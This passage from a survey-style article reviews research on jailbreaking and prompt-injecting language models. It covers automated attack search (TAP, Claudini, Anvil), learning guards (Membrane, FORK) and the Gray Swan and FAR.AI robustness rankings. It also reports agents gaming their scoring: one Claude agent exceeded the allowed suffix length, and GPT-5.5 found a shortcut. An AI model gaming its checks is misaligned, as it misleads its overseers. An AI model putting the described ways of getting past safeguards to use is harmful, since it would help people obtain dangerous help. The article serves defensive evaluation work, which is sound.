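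Rebuilding the benchmark needs little human work, and adding more development models and attacks made it more effective. The organisers of both contests also plan to replace old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues aim to run a new contest every quarter, and ART's prompts are meant to stay private. But a rebuilt set covers only weaknesses that the attacks can find in the development models. If those models are all small and open, the set may gradually become less relevant to the best-defended closed models.

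### Reusing the search instead of the prompt

Hofer and colleagues also ran TAP directly on GPT-5, so their results let us compare reusing a prompt with reusing a search method. Across all 80 combinations of task and attack goal, strings developed on small open models succeeded in less than 1% of trials. TAP's best version succeeded in 4.7% of trials, and at least one of its four runs found a working attack on 30% of the combinations.

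The successful strategies also differed between targets. Injections that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5, where the successful injections fitted in with the user's task. The search method therefore still worked on the new target, even though the attacks it had found earlier did not.

TAP still needed a strong attacker model. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the writer of the injections in that test, the success rate fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. The injections were meant to work on many tasks, but against GPT-5 they never succeeded on travel bookings, a kind of task that TAP's search hadn't included.

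### Claudini: agents that improve the search

*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that improve the algorithms used to search for attacks. The main agent uses Claude Opus 4.6 and starts with a library of 33 published attack algorithms and their past results. It writes a new algorithm, tests it with a fixed amount of computing power, studies the score and tries again. Every new algorithm joins the library, so the agent accumulates experience in how to search.

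These algorithms look for a suffix that makes a model produce a particular text, and they need access to the model's weights. The score is a *loss*, which measures how unlikely the model is to produce the wanted text t₁, t₂, …, given the suffix x:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p( tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ )

A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to produce it.

The target in the first experiment was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that other systems can use to filter harmful messages. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of these 40 queries. Two independent runs of the agent produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%.

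The second experiment is a stronger test of transfer. The agent tried to make three small models produce random text, a task unrelated to harm or prompt injection. The researchers then ran its best algorithm on the 70-billion-weight version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in data. The algorithm made the model output a chosen word on all 50 held-out tasks. The best earlier algorithm succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning.

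Only the search method transferred here. The algorithm had full access to MetaSecAlign's weights and developed new suffixes for it. The result shows that an attacker can improve a search method on small, unrelated models and then use it on a well-defended one, but not that a suffix from a small model would have worked.

### How much the library matters

To see how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers gave them only one published algorithm, from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper, and left their internet access on. The table shows the lowest loss each agent reached on the random-text task.

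| Agent | One earlier algorithm | Full library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The size of these numbers suggests that they are averages per token. If so, each token of the target text had a typical probability of about 89% in Opus's result with the full library and about 12% in its result with one algorithm.

"Collapsed" is too strong a word for Opus's performance without the library, though it fits GPT-5.5's better. The strongest published algorithm had a loss of 3.78 in its original form and 1.70 after automatic tuning. Opus, starting from only one algorithm, ended up between the two. GPT-5.5 did much worse than the published algorithm and mostly kept adjusting the settings of the one algorithm it had.

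The test may even understate the value of earlier work, because Opus found another published attack on the internet and so didn't have to invent everything itself. But the table gives training losses, not success rates on held-out attacks, so we can't tell from it how much the library added to the 80% or 100% in the main experiments.

The agents made most of their progress by combining published algorithms and adjusting their settings, and they rarely came up with new ideas. That was enough to beat every earlier method, which suggests that researchers had left a lot of existing knowledge unused. Evaluators who run published attacks with their default settings probably underestimate what those attacks can do.

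Experience gained this way also needs a held-out test. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude stopped improving the algorithm and began exploiting the scoring rules, for example by making the suffix longer than allowed. The training loss fell sharply, but the changes didn't help on new queries. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts, and the researchers excluded it from their main comparison.

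The researchers argue that every new defence should have to withstand agents like these. That is reasonable for open models, and for developers who can test their own closed ones. Outsiders can't run the algorithms on a closed model, so a better search on open models helps them test it only if the resulting suffixes transfer. Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that they seldom do.

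## Anvil, Membrane and FORK: defences that learn from attacks

Claudini's agents improved their attacks against a fixed target. Nearly every attacker discussed so far also faced a fixed target, except those trained by self-play. But hosted models change, and their providers can retrain a filter after seeing an attack, keep records that link conversations, and close an attacker's account. A test that lets only the attacker learn may therefore overstate the danger, by an amount that depends on how fast the defender learns and whether it sees the attacks at all.

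### Rounds of testing and repair

In 2024, researchers proposed patching a defence using a few observed examples of each new jailbreak instead of trying to stop every attack in advance. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes rapid response in its plan, along with bug bounties, threat intelligence and offline monitoring.

Anthropic had also been working this way with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two bodies tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Testers found weaknesses before and after release, Anthropic repaired them, and the testers tried again. Some repairs were simple patches, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that Anthropic could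 fix only by restructuring the whole safeguard. Later, the testers built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one.

The testers knew far more than an ordinary attacker because Anthropic gave them unprotected versions of its models, the classifiers' scores and documents on how the safeguards worked. Anthropic describes repairs but gives no success rates for successive versions, so readers cannot tell how much harder each repair made the next attack.

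*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that refused only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. By the end of 2026, though, Anthropic had an attacker that worked much faster than people.

### Anvil: Claude as attacker

Anthropic published Anvil in November 2026. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes it as a system that runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel against a model and its classifiers. Researchers can suggest opening strategies. Each session then adjusts its requests to the target's replies, and Anthropic uses the results to find weak points and compare new versions of the safeguards. Because the sessions are independent, any experience from earlier attacks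 has to come through the researchers' suggestions or a library of successful past attacks.

The first test paired eight questions about biological weapons, taken from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, with each of three generations of production classifiers. In 24 to 48 hours, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers had in 23 of the 24 combinations and an equally severe one in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) adds that the human results came from programmes held between April and September. In one, testers worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

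People still found a wider range of attacks than Anvil did. Claude sorted samples from both into 54 strategies, of which 30 were common to both, 18 came only from people and six only from Anvil. The strategies that only people found were less effective, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for Anvil's own. But a developer who fixed only what Anvil found would leave a third of the strategies unaddressed.

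In a cybersecurity test with six tasks and four versions of the target, Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for the first success. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported 11 successes, but nine of those relied on a second model with weaker safeguards or none. Anthropic's previous automated attacker completed 75 of 124 tasks on a similar budget, while Anvil completed 118. Unlike the older system, Anvil has tools for probing the classifiers' scores. Outside attackers normally can't see those scores, so Anvil's results probably overstate what an outsider could do with the same number of messages.

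The safeguards did make attacks take more messages. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. An attack that needs thousands of messages also gives a provider many chances to notice it.

### Old attacks and new ones after an update

Anthropic also used Anvil to improve a classifier that stops people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. This case allows a rare comparison of how the same defence performed against fixed attacks, an adaptive attacker and real users, although it doesn't involve refusing harmful requests.

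For the adaptive test, Anthropic assembled 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Starting from these strategies cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours, and the test still ranked versions of the defence in the same order. The table compares results before and after the updates.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks that got past the classifier | Not stated | 31.5% | 0.4% |
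| Anvil's requests until half the sessions succeed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Anvil's requests until half the sessions succeed | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The classifier had learned the saved attacks almost completely and performed almost 80 times better on them. If each of Anvil's requests had also become 80 times less likely to succeed, Anvil would have needed roughly 80 times as many. It needed three to three and a half times as many, so new attacks had become only moderately harder.

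The 79 sessions start from strategies that Anthropic already knew, so they measure how much an update slows an experienced attacker, but not whether it would stop an unfamiliar strategy. Real traffic is closer to a held-out test because those attackers chose their own methods. The improvement there ranged from about half to complete, but Anthropic made other changes in the same period, and its figures can include only attempts that it recognised.

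### Membrane: remembering the harmless request too

Classifiers need retraining to learn something new. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) instead gives a small model a written memory that it consults before deciding whether to let a request through.

A guard that stores only attacks may start to refuse anything that resembles one. After storing an attack that used a fictional story to ask for weapons instructions, for example, it may block ordinary fiction. Each entry in Membrane's memory therefore contains both the conditions for blocking a request and a description of similar requests to allow. The program files entries by attack strategy rather than subject, so an entry about persuasion can apply to both weapons and fraud.

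The memory grows from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. If the guard lets the harmful one through or blocks the harmless one, a language model decides whether to add, change or delete an entry. A second program rejects duplicates and badly formed entries.

Choi and colleagues measure both kinds of error together. If FRR is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the guard blocks, the score is

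F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)]

A guard that blocks everything scores zero, and so does one that blocks nothing. With 10% of each error, the score is 90%.

The main test used 320 harmful HarmBench requests and 320 similar harmless ones, after the guard had built its memory from 80 other pairs. Membrane had the best F1 against all six attacks, including PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo. Two of the attacks, ReNeLLM and FlipAttack, almost never succeeded. On AgentHarm, Membrane refused 7% to 14% of harmless requests, compared with 28% to 53% for other guards with a memory and up to 85% for guards without one. These rates can't be compared with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, because Choi and colleagues chose harmless requests that resemble attacks, and most real traffic doesn't.

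The researchers froze Membrane's memory for this test, but the attacker developed its prompts on the model behind the guard, not against Membrane itself. The researchers then sent the same prompts to every defence. This allows a fair comparison between guards, but it turns even TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo into fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues' retest of 12 defences showed that such results can be badly misleading.

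In a further test, the guard kept adding to its memory while it faced a stream of attacks of a kind left out of its preparation. Learning during the stream improved F1 in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 13.4 points on HarmBench and 32.2 on AgentHarm. So a guard can learn a new kind of attack from experience. But this test was as one-sided as those the objection criticises, because only the defender learned. The guard also received a harmless counterpart for every attack and was told when it had made a mistake. A provider would have to get that information some other way, since its own filters miss the jailbreaks that succeed.

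### FORK: an attacker that reads the refusals

When a guard explains why it blocked something, an attacker can use the explanation to decide what to try next. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of a tenant who asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after a notice from the landlord, to which an attacker has added a new bank account. If the guard blocks the payment without explanation, the agent may give up and leave the rent wrong. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in two earlier records, the attacker can forge a record. FORK instead tells the agent that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient, which helps the agent without giving the attacker a condition to fake.

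FORK's guard checks each action before the agent takes it. Its experience consists of written advice on what to block and how to explain a refusal. Training works like this:

1. An attacker makes five attempts at a harmful goal. It reads the guard's messages and a summary of its earlier attempts.
2. The guard also faces a harmless task in the same setting, so it can't do well by blocking everything.
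3. A program checks what actually changed, such as whether the money moved.
4. Language models turn successes and failures into new advice for each side. The attacker's advice uses only what a real attacker could see.
5. The next round brings back earlier opponents as well as the latest, so that the guard doesn't forget old attacks.

Man and colleagues ran four rounds for each side on 65 pairs of tasks, then froze the guard's advice. The main test, FORK-World, has 677 other scenarios with an attacker that responds to the guard's messages. Averaged over three agents, the attack success rate fell from 78.4% to 14.1%, while the best competing defence lowered it only to 55.0%.

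The next table covers one of those agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, in scenarios with a legitimate user. The last column shows the share of users' tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Guard | Fixed AgentDojo attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 73.9% | 93.8% |
| ToolShield | 0.1% | 65.9% | 88.9% |
| TS-Guard | 0.0% | 62.6% | 91.2% |
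| FORK with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.0% | 93.8% |
| FORK with Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.0% | 81.8% |

The fixed attacks make the unguarded agent look safe, although most of the adaptive scenarios come from the same AgentDojo collection. The adaptive attacker also had five attempts instead of one and could alter the user's message, so adaptation doesn't account for the whole difference. The guard's effect on task completion depends on the model that runs it. The completion rate did not fall with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it fell by 12 points with the smaller Qwen model.

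Unlike Membrane, FORK was therefore tested on attacks written after it was finalised. But the five attempts in the final test were independent, so the attacker could adapt during an attempt but not carry its lessons into the next. Man and colleagues chose linked attempts for training because independent ones "would only resample the attack". The attacker had much less experience to draw on than the guard. A learning attacker might find one approach that works in many scenarios and do better than 14%.

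The wording of refusals also affected attack success. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time against a guard that gave no explanation, and hand-written rules for explaining refusals raised the rate to 39.3%. FORK's learned messages lowered it to 31.1%, and the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack rose by 9.8 percentage points.

### Account bans and what the provider remembers

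A guard that checks each request in isolation keeps no record of an attacker after the conversation ends. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attacker succeeded about half as often when the target kept the conversation in memory, so memory can help a provider a good deal. UK AISI recommends that defenders look for suspicious patterns across their traffic rather than judge one exchange at a time.

Providers are building tools for this. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation immediately after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. The detection rates don't account for misuse that both methods missed. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a million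 harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, too many for automatic bans. The assessment also comes too late to stop an attack that has just succeeded, though it can stop the next one.

Bans also affect attackers that need many calls much more than those that need few. Suppose a provider detects each call with a 10% chance, independently, and closes the account at once. TAP averaged about 52 calls per success in the AutoDAN-Turbo study, so it would almost always be banned first (1 − 0.9⁵² ≈ 99.6%). AutoDAN-Turbo needed about seven calls once its library was finished, which gives a 52% risk of a ban. Detection therefore makes experience more valuable to an attacker, especially experience gained elsewhere. Attackers can practise on other models or in a simulation, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the vending machine, and they can open new accounts.

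Providers can't always see enough to connect the attempts. Some business customers, for example, require that Anthropic keep none of their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that looks for misuse spread over many requests from these customers while the conversations stay in the customers' own cloud. The tool has been in public beta since November.

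Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, from fraud to suspected state espionage, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and used to strengthen its safeguards. It also reports that persistent attackers keep testing those safeguards. It cannot include operations that nobody noticed.

Stricter blocking would catch more attacks but also stop legitimate work. On Fable 5, Anthropic expects to block activities such as penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it has better ways to ensure that only people it trusts have access.

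### Which side learns faster?

On hosted models, defenders quickly learn to stop particular attacks. The replay results for Anthropic's classifier show this, as does GPT-5.6, which stopped every saved human injection after training on GPT-Red's attacks. Defenders are slower to learn to stop an attacker that adapts. Anvil broke all three generations of the biology classifiers within two days, and the later updates against reasoning extraction only tripled its costs.

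The answer also depends on the attacker. Two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, so the defences now seem able to withstand many human attackers. An attacker with a system like Anvil would do better, and Anvil succeeds more often when a stronger Claude model runs it. A better attacker model could therefore offset a threefold rise in cost, even if it learned nothing about the new defence.

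The objection to frozen tests is still partly right. A success rate may no longer hold a month after it was measured, and a provider that repairs a universal jailbreak protects all its users at once. But an attacker that needs three hours to break in can keep exploiting the weakness until the provider notices. A frozen test gives a reasonable estimate of the risk in that period if the attacker's budget is realistic. Neither Membrane's nor FORK's main test measured what happens when both sides keep learning.

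### Models that nobody can recall

None of these repairs reaches copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but can't replace those copies, read their conversations or ban their users. Owners of a copy can also remove its refusals by changing the weights, so they don't need a jailbreak.

Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, compared Google's official Gemma 4 12B with a version altered in this way. They questioned both without jailbreaks and had a model grade each answer three times. The grader found harmful help in 26 of 663 judgments (4%) for the official release and 470 (71%) for the altered one. A one-shot test of the official release would not reveal this change.

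They then had an AI agent retrain the altered model for 12 hours. On questions held back until the end, harmful help fell to one of 663 judgments, but refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 of 348. This rise exceeded their limit of five percentage points, although the version the agent chose had met it on the development questions. Even a perfect repair would not help with copies whose owners want the refusals removed.

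Altered open models can also help people attack hosted ones. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the Claude model that runs Anvil, the safeguards blocked 97% of its red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An attacker could avoid this obstacle by using an altered open model instead of a hosted one, though the open model would probably be a weaker attacker. Gemma 4 12B, for example, is far less capable than the Claude models behind Anvil.

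## Two public rankings: success in one attempt and the cost of a reliable jailbreak

Most people who choose between AI models can't run an attacker like Anvil, so they depend on published scores. Two organisations rank current models by how well they withstand jailbreaks. Gray Swan, the security firm behind several of the contests described earlier, reports how often a single attempt succeeds, while FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a subject.

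### Gray Swan's one-attempt scores

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from December 2026, includes tests of 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The jailbreaks are either single messages or whole conversations. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The table gives the results for three models with reports from November.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
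|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These scores measure success in one attempt, but that attempt can use an attack that somebody spent many hours developing. Gray Swan runs the Arena, a series of public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money, and says these competitions "source the attacks we test with". It has held 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations. The prompts in Jailbreak Distillation similarly incorporate the results of earlier attacks.

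In a tally covering 26 models, 4,508 contestants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times. Only about a quarter of them (1,179) had any success, but they averaged 133 breaks each. This high average suggests that people who found something that worked reused it on other goals and models, although a few prolific contestants may account for many of the breaks.

Skill at jailbreaking doesn't require technical training. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the first contest, contestants often broke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. Models have since become much harder to attack, and Gray Swan's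 chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them. If the contests attract fewer capable people, they could miss attacks that a well-funded attacker would find, and models would score better without being any safer.

The scores also depend on which attacks go into the test. Between 15% and 50% of attacks from an Arena contest also worked on other models, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025). A model tested only with attacks developed on other models should therefore look safer than one on which some of the attacks were developed. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and they should at least become outdated more slowly than public test sets.

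Several of the companies in the ranking are also Gray Swan's customers. Kahn names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a prompt-injection contest this autumn. These ties are a good reason to want a second ranking from someone else, though they aren't evidence of bias.

### What happens after the first attempt

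A score of 1.4% is a poor guide to how often someone who keeps trying would succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 51% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. The real rates should be lower, because some goals are much harder than others, but Gray Swan's repeated prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 show that success rates can still rise steeply with more attempts.

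Gray Swan also publishes break rates from the contests themselves, measured as the share of attempts that succeed. In a November contest with 24 models, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contestants can adapt, which should raise their success, but their failed experiments also count as attempts and lower the rate. GPT-Red's success rates per call are affected in the same way. A model's contest score therefore can't be compared directly with its score on the weapons tests.

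### How FAR.AI builds its attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in July 2026. The researchers assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly techniques adapted from papers, public code and online forums. They rewrote the techniques because providers tend to block exact prompts that have circulated widely. Some blocks carry the harmful request, while others change how it looks or add a fixed follow-up message, and the blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

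Timm and colleagues made two sets of attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations of building blocks at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from blocks that tend to work. Neither set changes in response to the target. They left out attackers that search against a live model, such as TAP, because running one for so many attacks and goals would have cost too much.

The goals cover five subjects, with 72 goals each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Half of the goals are technical requests with little or no legitimate use, and the others state a harmful purpose more openly. Timm and colleagues call an attack *universal* if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in one subject. To save money, they first try every attack on eight goals per subject and drop it from any subject where it succeeds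 on fewer than four. They repeat this with 24 goals before using all 72.

The table compares these results with a simpler test in which the researchers sent each bare request ten times and counted the request if any of the ten answers was harmful.

| Model | Bare requests answered, out of 360 | Universal, out of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, out of 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
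|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol performed the same on bare requests, each answering one out of 360, even with ten tries per request. But almost half of the expert's attacks were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were universal against GPT-5.6 Sol.

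The two sets of attacks also show how much one person's earlier experience helps. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a 12-fold difference. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%, a 26-fold difference. The expert hadn't tailored the set to any particular model, so the advantage came from general knowledge of what works.

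But random combinations are a weak baseline, since many include building blocks that interfere with each other. The expert and random sets also exposed broadly the same weaknesses. Across the ten pairings of these two models with five subjects, the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Experience made attacks much more successful here without changing where they succeeded, so the random set alone could have identified the weak subjects.

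### The price of the first universal jailbreak

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is a simple average. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on random attacks and found 63 universal jailbreaks. The figure covers calls to the model and applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

An average of this kind makes a model look too cheap to break if many of its jailbreaks are near copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker takes attacks in random order and tries each on eight goals. If at least four succeed, the attacker continues to a total of 103 goals to make sure that the attack really is reliable, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

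cost = c · (8 + 95s) · (n / W) · R

Here c is the average price of a call, s is the share of attacks that pass the first check, n is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. R corrects for near copies. It equals 1 if all the successful attacks are different and is larger if they resemble each other.

In a hypothetical example, a call costs five cents, 10% of attacks pass the first check, one in 50 passes both, and R is 2. The attacker then needs 17.5 calls per attack and has to work through the equivalent of 100 attacks, which takes 1,750 calls and costs $87.50.

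By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. These ranges exclude biology, where neither set produced one. The models rank in the same order as before, but the order of the subjects changes. Cyberattacks are Grok 4.5's cheapest subject in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), at $24, but its most expensive by this method, apart from biology. This is probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea.

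In the same announcement, FAR.AI overstates the result when it writes that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject. An attack counts if it reaches 75% in just one subject, and no attack reached that threshold in biology on Grok 4.5.

A learning attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak as a ready-made strategy, so the dollar figure is the price of finding it the first time, like the tries used on the first goal in the 16-strategy example. But FAR.AI's formula assumes that the attacker picks each attack at random, without learning from the ones that failed. An attacker that learned which building blocks helped would probably pay much less, as the expert's results suggest.

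### What "held" means

FAR.AI says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran", but some harmful requests may still have succeeded. An attack that worked on a third of the chemical-weapons goals would not be universal, and would probably have dropped out after the first eight goals. A one-in-three chance might still be enough for a person with one dangerous question.

The figure of $14,200 comes from the number of attacks tried. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks from the same pool would work, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Someone choosing at random should then expect to try more than 330 attacks before finding one that works. Timm and colleagues convert such a search into dollars. But the pool has over 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

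The same $14,200 appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. The figure is therefore a limit of the test, not an estimate of any one model's strength, and it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also assumes random search, and an attacker with better methods might find a universal jailbreak for less.

Errors by the automatic judge make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judge had marked 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and 23.6% of successful attacks as failures. If these error rates held for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a perfect attack would score only 67% on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because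 the judge should miss fewer of the most complete answers, and the expert's attacks did include ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

Filters are a more likely reason for the good results in biology. The interfaces to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked between 81% and 100% of the bare biology requests before the model could answer. They blocked far fewer in the other subjects, and Gemini's blocked almost none.

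The two models that resisted the attacks also seem to have done so in different ways. Fable 5's interface blocked every bare request in all five subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but less than 3% of those about chemical weapons, so in chemistry the model itself did most of the refusing. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's cybersecurity filter a larger "safety margin" than earlier models had, so the filter blocks more harmless requests to be surer of stopping harmful ones. FAR.AI's cost figure doesn't account for harmless requests that a model refuses.

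Timm and colleagues say that attackers who search against a live model can be particularly effective on the most robust targets, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The ranking is therefore least informative about the two models at the top. Fable 5 resisted all 1,500 fixed attacks, but TAP, which searches this way, succeeded on some goals against it in Franco's test.

FAR.AI fairly calls its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The attacks are cheap and use known techniques, and the judge rarely counts a refusal as a success, so failing this test is strong evidence of weak safeguards. Passing it is much weaker evidence that safeguards are strong.

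Good results on weapons may not extend to other subjects either. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took the group about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have put most of their effort into guarding against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and both rankings concentrate on areas where safeguards are likely to be strongest.

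### Do the two rankings agree?

Gray Swan's newest reports cover a later generation of models than FAR.AI's July test, so comparing developers makes more sense than comparing individual models. OpenAI ranks ahead of Google in both. In Gray Swan's reports, a single attempt at chemical misuse is four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. In FAR.AI's test, 249 of the 1,500 attacks were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were universal against GPT-5.6 Sol.

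FAR.AI's test doesn't distinguish between the four models in biology, because none had a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's scores still differ, with 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Counting every success can reveal differences between models even when no attack reaches 75% on any of them.

Two organisations using different attacks got the same order, which makes it less likely that either result comes from an odd choice of prompts. But both collections draw on techniques people had already found, so both could miss a weakness that only a new search would expose, as Jailbreak Distillation did with Circuit Breakers.

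The two measures can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 attacks on two models. Against model A, every attack works on a different random 5% of goals. Against model B, one attack works on 90% of goals and the other 99 never work. A single attempt succeeds 5% of the time against A and 0.9% of the time against B. Gray Swan's measure would therefore rank B well above A, but FAR.AI's would rank A higher because only B has a universal jailbreak.

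B is the easier target for an attacker who wants help with many requests, because finding a good attack on B takes about 50 tries but the attack can then be reused, while A takes about 20 tries for every new goal. Gray Swan's measure better reflects what happens when someone tries a single borrowed attack, and FAR.AI's is closer to the risk from someone who can search for an attack and then reuse it.

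Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which covers 15 somewhat older models, shows that real scores can also change a lot with the type of attack. Single messages succeeded at almost the same rate against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). When the attacker could continue over several turns, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. The success rate against one version of Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points over several turns, while the rates against three Amazon models fell. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain why some rates rose and others fell.

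### What developers report

Developers' safety reports increasingly include more than one type of attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate tests for fixed jailbreaks and for attacks over several turns, which is useful because a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Comparing the results with those of Gray Swan or FAR.AI still requires checking which safeguards were on. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI ran its multi-turn jailbreak test without the product's filters, whereas FAR.AI attacked the models through their public interfaces, with filters on.

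An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much this choice can hide. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. The tests included requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout, but an early version with the separate biological filters switched off rarely refused.

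A test of the complete product would have given this model a perfect score on that task. But an attacker who learned how to get past the filters would have met almost no further resistance and could have reused the method on other requests. SecureBio reported the problem before the release in November, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the task even without the filters. Testing each layer separately can therefore show how much an attacker would gain from a single discovery.

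### Anthropic's scale for the severity of jailbreaks

A count of successes treats a jailbreak that produces one mediocre answer like one that opens up a whole field. Anthropic has drafted a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, to distinguish them. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

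- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If it adds nothing, the level is 0 whatever the other scores are.
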